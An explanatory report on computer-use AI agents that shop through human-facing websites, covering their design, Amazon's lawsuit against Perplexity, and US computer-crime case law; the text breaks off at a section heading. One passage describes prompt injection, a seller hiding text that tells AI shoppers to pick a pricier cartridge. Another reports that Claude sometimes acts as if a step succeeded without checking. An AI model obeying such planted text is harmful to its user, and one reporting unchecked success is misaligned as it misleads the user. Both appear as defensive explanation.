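# Governing AI agents that act through interfaces built for human users

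## What happens when an AI agent uses a website made for people?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a graphical interface made for people. It reads the screen, clicks, scrolls and types, and it needs no special arrangement with the company that runs the website. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for one such product, lists tasks such as comparing utility plans, finding an appointment at a motor vehicle office and updating records in accounting software. Much of this work happens inside the user's existing accounts. The user has asked for the work, but the accounts are on other companies' computers, and those companies may not want agents using them.

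A shopper might ask an agent to buy printer toner, for at most $60, from a retailer where the shopper has an account. The retailer's terms of service, the contract it offers customers as a condition of using the site, may forbid agents. The US radio programme Marketplace reported in *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) that some retailers allow shopping agents, while others, including Amazon, block them.

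The shopper is the user, and the retailer is the platform, the business whose website or app the agent uses. The agent developer is the company that builds the agent and usually runs the AI model behind it. There is often a fourth party, who takes no part in the transaction but can be harmed by it. Suppose the shopper once sent a present to a sister, whose name and home address are still saved in the account. The agent may read them on the checkout page or send the toner to her by mistake.

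### The working loop

The model at the centre of a computer-use agent never touches the website. In the design that Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lays out for programmers, a separate application stands between the two. It takes the model's requests, carries them out in a real browser or desktop, and returns the results. OpenAI's *Computer use*, the equivalent guide from the developer of ChatGPT, describes nearly the same cycle. For the toner order it would run like this:

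1. The application sends the model the task in plain words, along with the actions the model may request. Anthropic's current set has 17, among them clicking, typing, scrolling, waiting and zooming in on small print.
2. The model usually asks for a look at the page before anything else, and the application sends one back, either as a screenshot or as a text version of the page's code.
3. The model returns an action, such as a click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down, or the words "black toner" for the search box.
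4. The application performs that action in the browser. If the click would make a browser request a new page from the retailer, it does so now, just as it would after a human click.
5. The application sends back a fresh view of the page. The model checks whether the action worked and requests another, until it has nothing left to request and answers the shopper in text, or until it reaches a limit on rounds that the programmer has set.

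Agents differ in how they read the page. *WebFovea*, a 2026 paper on the reliability of web agents, distinguishes two kinds. Vision-based agents look at screenshots and act on pixel coordinates. DOM-based agents receive the page as a numbered list of elements, taken from the document object model (DOM), the browser's internal map of the page. To a DOM-based agent, the retailer's page is a series of lines such as "button, Add to cart, number 14", and the agent clicks by giving the number. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes a tool that allows both methods. The company recommends numbered elements where a page has a usable structure, because a number still works after the layout shifts and a pixel coordinate may not. Screenshots are still necessary for things the page's code does not describe, such as a remote desktop shown inside the page.

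Anthropic warns that its model, Claude, sometimes carries on as if an action had succeeded without checking the result. It suggests instructing the model to take a screenshot after every step and state whether the step worked. This problem is more pressing because both companies now let the model return several actions in one batch, so an agent could fill in a field, tick a box and press the order button before the model sees the page again. Anthropic therefore advises programmers who want a person to approve consequential actions to run the approval check before each action in the batch.

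People who write a website's content can also use it to manipulate an agent. A seller could hide a line in a product description telling any AI shopper to choose the $90 cartridge. In this attack, called prompt injection, text placed in content an agent reads makes it follow someone other than its user. Anthropic has trained Claude to resist prompt injection and runs classifiers (smaller detection models) over screenshots to catch it, but acknowledges that Claude still follows such commands in some circumstances. OpenAI tells programmers to count only direct instructions from the user as permission. This is a sound rule for building an agent, but it can't guarantee that the model will follow it.

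### How this differs from other software on the web

Software has visited websites for decades, but mostly under arrangements that do not fit an AI agent using a site made for people. An API is an interface that a platform provides for software. The platform decides which requests the API accepts and commonly issues a key to each client it approves, so it grants permission before the client does anything. A search engine's crawler collects pages in bulk for an index. It normally reads what any visitor could read, has no customer account and buys nothing. People do log in and buy things through a conventional browser, but they choose each click themselves.

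A computer-use agent can log in and buy things through the interface built for people, with software choosing the clicks. The retailer in the example may have an API for business partners and a policy on crawlers, but neither would help it much in deciding how to handle the toner order. Some websites have begun to offer their own tools that agents can call from within a page, and OpenAI's desktop app supports this. These tools are closer to an API because the site has chosen to provide them.

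### Local agents and cloud agents

Current products differ in where the browser in this loop runs. A local agent sends requests to the platform from the user's own device, while a cloud agent sends them from the developer's servers.

Several large developers offer local agents as additions to the Chrome browser. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes an extension that asks for permission to read webpage text and control the browser, and that works in the user's own Chrome with the accounts already signed in there. OpenAI has a Chrome extension that gives ChatGPT the same abilities. It also had its own browser, Atlas, which closed in July (MediaPost, *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes*, 2026). Google builds its version, auto browse, into Chrome itself. When it launched in January, 9to5Google (2026) described it as acting on the user's device while a model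 in the cloud decides what to do.

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its browser, Comet. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, filed a court brief with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). According to the brief, Comet has three parts: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an assistant that runs inside it, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers.

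In the toner order, a local agent built this way would have the browser fetch and display the retailer's product page. The assistant would read the page and send the shopper's instruction, with information about the page, to the developer's servers. The model there would choose an action, and the assistant would carry it out. The browser would then send the resulting request to the retailer from the shopper's computer, and the developer's servers would never contact the retailer.

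The password also stays on the shopper's computer. When the shopper logs in, the retailer's server returns a cookie, a string of characters tied to that user. The browser sends it back on later visits so that the shopper does not have to log in again. EFF notes that Chrome and Firefox handle cookies the same way.

EFF was writing as an advocate, and readers could infer too much from its emphasis on what Perplexity's servers do not touch. Amazon alleged that Comet sends Perplexity at least some of the information it obtains from Amazon's pages, and EFF itself described the assistant as doing so when a task requires it. Similarly, TechSpot reported that Google's auto browse streams its page interactions to Google's servers for the model to process. "Local" therefore describes the route requests take to the platform, and does not guarantee that what the agent reads, such as the sister's address,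 stays on the user's device.

The main current example of a cloud agent is the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks. According to OpenAI, it runs on a separate computer, shares no cookies or saved passwords with the user's own browser, and can keep working after the user has turned off their devices. The retailer would receive the agent's requests from OpenAI's machine. They would carry a cryptographic signature that lets a website verify where they came from, as OpenAI explains in *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*.

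The cloud agent pauses at the retailer's sign-in page. A second model checks the page for signs of phishing, and the shopper then types the password into a secure form that passes it straight to the remote browser. OpenAI states that the model cannot see the password and that the company does not store it. The signed-in session, however, stays in the remote browser for later tasks until it expires or the shopper clears it. The session matters more than the password in determining who can act in the account, because a live session is enough to place an order.

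The line between the two designs is not always clear. Anthropic and OpenAI both put a browser inside their desktop apps that runs on the user's computer but keeps its own logins, so an agent can run locally without entering the accounts open in the user's everyday browser. Programmers can also build their own agents on a rented model. Anthropic explains that websites then see the network identity of whoever runs the browser, which may not be the company that made the model.

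Password handling varies in the same way. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes how the company's password manager signs in without sharing the password with the model, and Anthropic offers something similar through the password manager 1Password. But Anthropic advises programmers whose agents must log in to put the username and password in the prompt, where the model reads them. It also warns that logins raise the risk of harm from prompt injection.

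### What the agents can do in late 2026

AI agents that use websites made for people are useful but still unreliable. *EverydayBench* (2026), a November benchmark, tested 23 agent configurations on 77 tasks on the live web, and the strongest passed 42 of them (54.55 per cent). That figure is weak evidence about shopping. Graders scored a finished piece of work, and the most common fault in the high-scoring configurations was claiming more than the cited webpage supported. An agent could make that mistake and still be able to add an item to a basket.

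AI agents often have more trouble getting into a website than using it. In *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, Voorhees (2026) described trying OpenAI's cloud agent just after its August launch. It did not work at all from Safari on a Mac, and some websites' security measures prevented a login. It worked better from an iPhone. One site required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, which Voorhees had to solve by hand over several rounds. The agent then fetched and analysed the data without trouble.

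Test scores from live websites therefore need careful interpretation. *Get In, Decide, Prove*, a 2026 paper on how ready merchants are for AI shoppers, points out that a failure on a live site can reflect the agent's limits, the site's restrictions, or both. An agent that is good at buying things will still score zero at a shop that blocks it, as Amazon did with Meta's Muse assistant in September (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Developers are meanwhile moving into work where mistakes are more serious than in shopping. In November, OpenAI announced computer-use agents for healthcare software in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*.

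### Who has permitted what

People who argue about these agents often use "permission" to mean several different things. Authentication is the check that whoever signs in has the right credentials. A shopper's agent passes it with the shopper's password or cookie, so the check does not show whether a person or a program is choosing the clicks. Authorization is permission, from someone entitled to give it, to enter a computer system or do a certain act there. Consent is a person's agreement to something that affects them, and it covers only what they had reason to understand they were agreeing to. Delegation is a user's grant of part of their own authority to an agent. For example, the shopper can buy anything in the shop but lets the agent make only one purchase of up to $60. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and to put it right or pay for it, and it may fall on someone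 who never approved the act.

The shopper's instruction plainly covers searching the shop and buying a suitable cartridge at $55. It can reasonably be read to cover logging in too, since the order requires it. But the shopper hasn't said whether the $60 limit includes delivery and tax, or whether an unbranded cartridge will do. The shopper also hasn't agreed to a toner subscription that brings the price of the first cartridge under the limit.

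The developer lets the shopper use the agent but leaves some steps for the shopper to complete or approve. Google may hand control to the user for the final payment, accepting terms of service and creating an account. OpenAI has its cloud agent ask in the chat before it pays. These checks can fill gaps in the shopper's instruction, but they don't change the retailer's refusal, because the developer has no authority over the retailer's website.

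The retailer has given the shopper an account and would accept every step of this toner order if the shopper carried it out personally. But it has withheld permission for an agent to take those steps, and therefore has given the developer no permission either. The sister has agreed only to let the shopper have her address. No one has asked her whether the developer's servers may receive it.

Whether the order is unauthorized depends on how one describes the agent. If it is the shopper's tool, like a browser, the retailer's permission to the shopper might be enough, and the ban on agents would be a rule about how customers may shop. If the developer is itself a visitor to the site, acting at the shopper's request, it needs its own permission, which the retailer has refused. A local agent fits the first description more easily, since only the shopper's computer contacts the retailer. With a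 cloud agent, the developer's machine sends the requests and holds the signed-in session, so the second description is harder to reject.

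## Why do platforms refuse agents that their own customers send?

A shop that blocks its customers' agents risks losing their orders, so it needs a reason to do so. The fullest public argument over those reasons comes from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. In March 2026, Amazon won a court order that kept the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser out of customer accounts, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw the order out in August (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Outside groups filed briefs on both sides, and much of their content concerns what would happen to shoppers, publishers and researchers if platforms could refuse agents at will, or could not refuse them at all.

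### The customer's permission

The user's case has three premises:

1. The customer may do a certain thing on the site, such as buying toner.
2. The customer may use tools to do it.
3. An agent is a tool.

If all three hold, the agent may buy the toner on the customer's permission and needs none of its own.

The *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argues along these lines for Perplexity. It says that a service "stands in the user's shoes" when it reaches what the user may see, at the user's request and with the user's consent. It also says that, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal anti-hacking statute, only the user acts. Under the first claim, the service's developer acts on the site and relies on the customer's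 permission, whereas under the second it needs no permission because it does not act. The Ninth Circuit took the view that it is the user who enters Amazon's computers.

How far the argument applies depends on what counts as a tool. An ordinary browser clearly does, since it fetches and displays the page the customer asked for, and nobody could shop on the web without one. Perplexity compared its assistant to the Safari browser when it does slightly more than that, filling in an address and payment details at checkout. As Rijo reports, Amazon answered that an agent does much more than passively display pages like a traditional browser, and that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges did not resolve that disagreement.

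Autofill shows that a tool can write on a page as well as display it. But it copies in facts the customer has already settled, whereas the toner agent may be choosing the cartridge. This makes the premise that an agent is a tool harder to defend, though how much harder depends on the instruction. An agent told to buy one particular cartridge has about as little to decide as autofill does, while one told to find something decent under $60 has much more.

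If a shop could forbid any tool its customers use, it could forbid screen readers, which read pages aloud so that blind people can use them. EFF warns that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would give websites that power over screen readers and password managers. It points to a threat Facebook made in 2020 against the developers of the Friendly Social Browser, which let people change how Facebook looked to them. A shop's power to forbid tools therefore needs some limit. One possible limit would let shops refuse agents but not screen readers, because a screen reader leaves every choice to the customer. But an agent can be an accessibility aid too. Someone who can't operate a checkout page may need software that makes some of the choices, and a rule against such software would exclude the people with the strongest claim to use it.

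A human assistant who has the customer's password is not a tool, so the three premises don't give the assistant permission. Yet hardly anyone would object to a secretary ordering toner from the boss's account. If that is acceptable, it's because customers can lend their permission to somebody else, which is a broader claim than saying they may use tools. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 US publishers, rejected this broader claim in a brief supporting Amazon. It argued that users cannot "pass along" their access to a bot or to any third party once the site's owner has told that party to stay out. On this view, the secretary may be allowed to use the boss's account until the retailer tells the secretary to stop.

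Ticket-buying bots cast doubt on the seemingly safest premise, that the customer is allowed to do what the agent does. A fan who may buy two seats might use a bot to buy 200 under different names, or to buy two in the first fraction of a second, ahead of everyone typing by hand. In the United States, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 prohibits circumventing the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. Sellers who let customers buy tickets have not agreed to let them buy any number at any speed. Similarly, an agent ordering toner for one household does what the retailer expected of a customer, but a million agents checking prices every minute may exceed those expectations, even though each of their users could have made any one of those visits.

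The argument is therefore at its best for an agent with narrow instructions that shops at roughly a person's pace.

### The owner's permission

Platforms' first argument is that they own the servers. A retailer gives the customer a login to a private part of its computers. Platforms argue that an AI company, as a separate business with its own interests, needs the retailer's permission to use that login, and that the customer cannot give this permission. Amazon's complaint described such access as trespass using code instead of a lockpick, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*.

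According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, the trial court found that Perplexity's Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's, and treated the two as separate requirements. Perplexity objected that this rule would let any platform block any outside agent, regardless of what the platform's users wanted.

The weakest part of the platforms' argument is the premise that the AI company itself accesses their sites. The News/Media Alliance told the court that Perplexity's bot runs on Perplexity's servers and obtains information from Amazon's. That description fits a cloud agent better than a local one like Comet. Platforms can reply that how the agent connects matters less than who chooses the clicks, and that Perplexity's model makes much of that choice. According to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*, Perplexity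 answered that Amazon had cast users as "mere deliverymen" for Perplexity, even though users switch the assistant on and direct it. Both descriptions are partly accurate, since the shopper sets the task and the developer's model works out how to carry it out.

If shoppers successfully argue that an agent is merely a tool, they may also find it harder to blame its developer for a bad purchase. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, which the court refused in September. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the association warned that the August ruling left great uncertainty about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does.

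### Harm and revenue

Ownership would explain why a retailer is allowed to refuse agents, but not why it wants to. Amazon and its supporters gave several reasons, and one way to sort them is to ask which would still apply to an agent that was secure, accurate and open about being an agent.

Account security is a serious objection to the agents people use today, though it would not apply to a secure agent. Amazon said that Comet put customer data at risk. Perplexity replied that it never receives customers' passwords, but prompt injection can still exploit an account that is already signed in. The News/Media Alliance also objected that no evident principle limits what Perplexity may collect from the pages its agent reads, or what it may do with that material. These are risks, not documented damage. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that the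 Ninth Circuit found that the harms Amazon cited did not justify the order.

Platforms may also refuse agents because of the mistakes they make. In a statement on the dispute, Amazon complained of a "significantly degraded shopping and customer service experience". According to Payments Dive, the lawsuit also accused Perplexity of not letting users shop for the best prices and of misappropriating the benefits of Prime, Amazon's paid membership. If an agent orders a cartridge that doesn't fit, the shopper will probably return it, and the retailer will bear the cost of a choice made by another company's model. Better agents would make such errors rarer, but until then the retailer has a fair complaint, because it can't prevent them.

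Server load is a weaker reason to refuse shopping agents than to refuse bulk scrapers. The News/Media Alliance wrote that bots add bandwidth costs, slow sites down and force owners to spend money on detecting them. It cited a 300 per cent rise in AI bot activity since 2025. But its main example is software that gets round paywalls to copy articles in bulk, whereas a shopping agent opens a few pages and buys something. Load could become a problem if agents made comparison so easy that they visited 50 shops for every purchase. Limiting the rate of requests would address that without a ban.

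Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. An agent that identified itself would avoid this complaint, but it would also be easy to block. Its developer has little reason to identify it to a shop that will refuse it however it behaves.

Platforms would still lose advertising revenue however much agents improved. A person looking for toner scrolls past sponsored listings and may buy a sponsored product, but an agent looking for the cheapest cartridge that fits has no reason to favour those listings. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon took about $68 billion from advertising in 2025, around a tenth of its revenue. EMARKETER puts the figure for the second quarter of 2026 at $19.8 billion and forecasts $83.34 billion for the year, a rise of more than a fifth. Perplexity said advertising was the real reason for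 its dispute with Amazon. CX Dive quotes its claim that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads, sponsored results" and in steering purchases with upsells and confusing offers.

Personalization is mostly an advertising concern. Amazon said that Comet interfered with the tailored shopping experience Amazon had built over decades. Amazon could also collect less customer data when agents make purchases, and EMARKETER identifies that data as a major selling point for Amazon's advertising business. Customers who send an agent have chosen to do without the tailoring, so its loss is hard to count as a harm to them, unless the agent misses a discount they would have wanted.

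An advertising business of this size gives Amazon a strong motive to refuse even good agents, so a promise of safer ones probably wouldn't end the dispute. The security complaint may still be sincere, since a company can worry about both security and advertising revenue.

Lost revenue can also harm other people, and publishers have a better claim here than Amazon. Amazon still makes a sale when an agent buys toner, but a newspaper may lose the advertising that paid for its reporting when an agent reads it for a user. The News/Media Alliance cites an investigative series on local police shootings that cost one newsroom $487,000. Advertisers are also harmed if disguised agents inflate the count of human readers, because they pay for people who never saw the ad. PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing* describes a brief from Digital Content Next,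 another publishers' group, which said that the online magazine Salon had lost a mid-sized ad buyer worried about visits from bots. Clear identification of agents would fix the problem for advertisers.

### Delivery apps and travel agencies

Amazon argues that an app that offers to buy from another business should operate openly and respect that business's decision on whether to take part. It says this is not unusual, because food-delivery apps work with the restaurants they take orders for, and online travel agencies work with the airlines whose tickets they book. Amazon gave the same justification in September when it blocked Meta's Muse.

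The industries Amazon cites did not always wait for consent. Delivery apps listed restaurants that had never agreed to it, and California responded with the Fair Food Delivery Act of 2020, which requires an agreement first. Airlines have sued services that compared or sold their fares. EFF counts Southwest's suit against FareChase and Ryanair's against Booking.com among decades of attempts to use the CFAA against comparison shopping. Intermediaries that ask permission today do so partly because of legislation and lawsuits. Amazon's examples therefore support a policy of requiring permission better than they show that Perplexity broke an existing custom.

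The comparison between shopping agents and food delivery apps has some merit as policy. A restaurant that never signed up with an app can still be blamed for a cold meal, just as a shop can be blamed when an agent orders the wrong cartridge. But a delivery app advertises the restaurant's menu to the public and takes orders through its own system, while a shopping agent goes to a shop where a particular customer already has an account, at that customer's request. The agent is more like a neighbour who offers to pick something up and does so without signing an agreement with the shop.

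### Amazon's own agent

Amazon also sends software to buy from other companies, through a "Buy for Me" feature that lets people shop for other brands' goods without leaving the Amazon app. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's 69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon had used the feature to list Perplexity's own merchandise without its consent. Perplexity argued that Amazon therefore had "unclean hands", a doctrine under which a party that has behaved badly in the same matter may be denied an injunction or another remedy based on fairness. Amazon had already told the trial judge in January that its shopping agent differs from Perplexity's and that the comparison is a distraction, according to Mealey's *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

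The accusation comes from Amazon's opponent in a lawsuit. Even if it is true, Amazon could defend both positions by treating silence as consent until someone objects. Amazon could then list a brand's goods until the brand objected, while Perplexity would have broken the rule by carrying on after Amazon told it to stop. This rule would be coherent but much looser than the one Amazon's supporters want, because it would let agents enter any shop that had not yet turned them away. The News/Media Alliance says that a user may bring a third-party bot to a website "if, and only if" the site and the bot's operator have reached an agreement. A brand that found its goods on Amazon without being asked could cite the same condition against Amazon.

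Buy for Me has less bearing on other platforms' objections to agents. A small retailer that has never sent out an agent can raise the same concerns about security, returns and server load, and Amazon's conduct doesn't weaken them.

### What a veto would cost other people

Amazon's AI shopping assistant, Rufus, tells customers about products sold on Amazon and does not compare them with other shops' products. EFF argues that an outside agent could make these comparisons quickly, and that Amazon can make such an agent much less useful by forcing it to leave out the world's largest seller. It cites an estimate that obstacles to airfare comparison let airlines such as Southwest raise prices, sometimes by more than 20 per cent, costing consumers $7.3 billion a year. Nobody yet knows whether shopping agents would lower prices by nearly as much. The mechanism is plausible, though, and the Ninth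 Circuit gave it some weight, saying in its August opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Journalists and academics worry about a platform veto because their methods closely resemble Comet's. The ACLU and Knight brief describes the Citizen Browser Project, which built a browser that let volunteers share what they saw in their Facebook and YouTube feeds. New York University's Ad Observatory gave Facebook users a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw while logged in. In both cases, software acted inside a user's session with the user's consent, possibly against the platform's wishes. Meta, Facebook's owner, threatened the Ad Observatory with legal action. The brief also cites a survey of 167 researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of the social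 network X had stalled, changed course or ended. Over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit from X.

The News/Media Alliance, which also has an interest in reporters' freedom, conceded that officials and companies have sometimes stretched computer-crime laws too far, and that reading public pages with software does not break those laws. It said the Amazon case was different because Perplexity had entered password-protected pages, for commercial purposes, after Amazon told it to stop.

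The Ad Observatory's extension and Comet both worked on pages behind a login, and both drew objections from the site's owner, Meta in one case and Amazon in the other. The only remaining difference is that the researchers had no commercial purpose, and a rule under which only the site's owner can grant permission has no obvious way to account for the visitor's purpose. Letting Amazon exclude Comet while preventing Meta from excluding the Ad Observatory would require a further rule, such as the legal protection for privacy-preserving public-interest research that the Knight Institute has asked Congress to create.

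### Shops that let agents in

Some retailers have chosen to work with agents. EMARKETER reports that Walmart and Etsy have direct relationships with ChatGPT, and expects them to benefit as people do more of their product research through AI. It suggests that smaller online shops may also welcome agents if the visits lead to sales, even at the risk of shops repeatedly undercutting each other's prices. A shop that earns little from advertising has less revenue to lose than Amazon, and an agent comparing prices may send it customers who would otherwise never have heard of it.

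An agreement between the shop and the agent's developer can settle many of the complaints about harm. The shop can require the agent to identify itself, cap its requests and decide in advance who pays for a mistaken order. In return, the shop agrees not to block the agent halfway through a purchase. Lost advertising revenue is harder to settle. A developer could offer to make up the loss, but a fee large enough to satisfy Amazon might leave shoppers no better off using an agent.

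Agreements also favour companies that are already large. OpenAI can negotiate with Walmart, but a small developer whose agent helps blind people shop can't negotiate with every retailer its users might choose. If the law required an agreement every time, as the publishers propose, those users could send their agent only to shops that had signed one with its developer.

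## What did earlier scraping cases settle about unauthorized access?

No general US law requires a company to reach an agreement before its software uses another company's website. Platforms that wanted such a rule have sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress wrote to address hacking. Between 2012 and 2025, US courts applied it to a headhunter, a social-network aggregator, a police sergeant and an online travel agency, among others. None of them used an AI agent, but a lawyer advising the toner shop or the agent's developer would start from these cases.

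### What a company has to prove

Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, set out the elements of the most common civil claim. The company suing must show that the defendant:

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorization, or in excess of the authorization it had,
3. and thereby obtained information
4. from a "protected computer",
5. and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 within one year.

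The U.S. Code's *Title 18 § 1030* defines "protected computer" to include any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which covers practically every web server. Its definition of loss is narrower. It includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, but it mentions lost revenue only in connection with an interruption of service. A shop whose site stays up would struggle to count revenue lost when an agent ignores its sponsored listings. Most of the argument is about the words "access" and "authorization", which the statute doesn't define.

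The original 1984 law protected government computers and those holding national security or financial data, and it carried only criminal penalties. In 1994 Congress let private parties sue for violations, according to *CFAA Background* from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. Two years later Congress extended the law to all protected computers. Together, these changes let almost any business with a website sue whoever committed the crime against it. Such suits appeal to platforms because they don't require a contract with the defendant, and platforms often have none with the companies whose software accesses their sites.

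But the civil claim still depends on a criminal offence, which carries up to five years in prison when committed for commercial advantage. If a court reads "without authorization" broadly for Amazon's benefit, prosecutors can use the same reading. Judges therefore apply the rule of lenity even in civil cases, resolving real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

### Borrowed passwords

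David Nosal left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry to start a competitor and persuaded colleagues who still worked there to send him material from its confidential database. Their passwords were valid, but the firm's policy forbade using the data this way. Prosecutors argued that breaking the policy meant exceeding authorized access. In 2012 an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that people do not exceed authorized access by violating restrictions on how they use information they are allowed to reach.

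The judges were concerned about how their ruling would affect people other than Nosal. Website terms are vague, few users know what they contain, and owners can change them without notice, as the Ninth Circuit recalled in *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016). If breaking them were a crime, someone who lied about their looks on a dating site could face prosecution.

Nosal lost a second appeal in 2016, over searches his colleagues made after they had also left Korn/Ferry and the firm had cancelled their logins. They used the password of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there and had lent it to them. The court held that they had no authorization, because only the firm could give it. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented, arguing that the majority had no workable way to distinguish this from the way millions of people share passwords.

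The majority replied that the case bore little resemblance to asking a spouse to log in to an email account and print a boarding pass, in a passage quoted in Proskauer's *CFAA Double Feature* (2016). Most people would agree, but the rule behind the reply is hard to find, because the email provider may never have approved the spouse either. The spouse differs from Nosal's colleagues in that nobody who controls the computers has told the spouse to keep out.

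### Facebook and the safe deposit box

A week later, the same court decided a case against Power Ventures, which ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks onto one page. At its users' request, Power logged in to Facebook with their credentials and used automated scripts to move content in and out, according to a casebook excerpt on Eric Goldman's blog, *Catching Up on Ninth Circuit CFAA Jurisprudence* (2017). Of the defendants in these cases, Power most resembles the developer of a cloud agent.

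In December 2008 Power offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 new friends. When a user clicked "Yes, I do!", Power posted the promotion through that user's Facebook account, and more than 60,000 emails went out through Facebook's system. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to get Power to join its official programme for outside developers. Power resisted. Facebook then blocked Power's IP address, and Power switched to other addresses.

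The Ninth Circuit held that Power's access became unauthorized after it received Facebook's cease-and-desist letter. Before the letter, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough, since clicking the button was like letting a friend use one's computer. After it, Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their data and pages, and from Facebook, which stored them on its servers. The court compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank may eject that person and refuse to let them back in, even though the friend lent them the key.

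This gave platforms something close to a veto over their users' consent. A platform did not have to approve an outside service in advance, but it could end the service's access with one letter, and the court did not require a good reason. In the bank story, the bank has a very good reason to turn the visitor away, because the visitor is carrying a shotgun. Facebook could point to many promotional messages, but the court's rule would have applied equally if Facebook had only wanted to keep out a competitor. A defender of the decision can answer that banks may turn away unarmed visitors too. In that case the shotgun is legally irrelevant, and including it makes the result look more obvious than it is.

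Seibler and Howe (2016), in *Who Determines Computer Crimes?*, quote the law professor Orin Kerr's alarmed summary of the ruling, that it is now a federal crime "to visit a website after being told not to visit it". Power cited Kerr and other critics when it petitioned the Supreme Court in 2017, but the Court declined to hear the case.

The decision also made an awkward distinction between terms of service and letters. Breaking a website's terms is not enough for liability, yet Power became liable after receiving a letter that cited, among other things, broken terms. The judges reasoned that the letter did more than recite the terms. It notified Power individually that it no longer had permission, so there was no risk of holding someone liable who didn't know. The evidence on this point included an embarrassing email in which Power's chief executive wrote that a block could become a "national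 battle that gets us huge attention".

Requiring notice addresses the worry that people could become criminals by accident, but it doesn't explain why the platform's wishes should outweigh the customer's. For that, the court relied on Facebook's ownership of the servers. In a footnote, the judges left open what would happen if terms of service automatically revoked permission from anyone who broke them. This matters for shopping agents because a retailer could easily write such a clause about them. In another footnote, the judges favoured outside services, writing that getting round an IP block would not by itself count as unauthorized use, because a blocked visitor may not know why the connection failed.

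### Gates up or down

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. In June 2021 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that this did not violate the CFAA. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that a person who may obtain information on a computer does not break this law by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. Justice Amy Coney Barrett called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area of it such as a folder or database.

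A person who lacks a required password is plainly not authorized to enter. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether a contract or a policy can also make access unauthorized. Project DISCO, a technology industry policy blog, read the Court's footnote on this point as separating insiders from outsiders. On that reading, employers might be able to bind their staff with policies, but outsiders, who never agreed to any, would probably be liable only for crossing a technical barrier.

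That reading would weaken the rule in Power Ventures. Power was an outsider, but its users' passwords still worked after Facebook sent its cease-and-desist letter. The only technical barrier Power bypassed was an IP block, and the Ninth Circuit had said that bypassing one was not enough by itself to make access unauthorized. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* found uncertainty about whether cease-and-desist letters can close a gate, although its author expected courts to read Van Buren's gate metaphor narrowly.

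A ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware and Pennsylvania, supports the same conclusion for insiders. Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025) describes two employees of a debt-collection firm who had an urgent licensing problem while one was home sick. The sick employee gave her login to her colleague, who used it to email her a spreadsheet of company passwords. This broke company policy, but in August 2025 the court found no CFAA violation. Both women still worked for the firm, however, so the ruling gives little guidance on outsiders whom a system's owner has banned.

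Collecting data from public pages may not count as unauthorized access. hiQ Labs collected LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view and used them to sell employers predictions about which staff might leave. LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter in 2017, and hiQ sued to keep its access. It won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in 2019. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of Van Buren, and in 2022 it reached the same result. It reasoned that "without authorization" implies a computer that people ordinarily need permission to enter. Nobody needed permission to view the public LinkedIn profiles, so LinkedIn's letter could not revoke it. Facebook, by contrast, had required a login to reach the data that Power took.

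In *Scraping Public Websites (Still) Isn't a Crime, Court of Appeals Declares*, Crocker (2022) describes the hiQ ruling as finding only that the CFAA "likely" does not bar scraping public websites. The court was reviewing a temporary order and never finally decided the question in hiQ's favor, and LinkedIn later defeated hiQ on a contract claim.

### Reading what the user has already received

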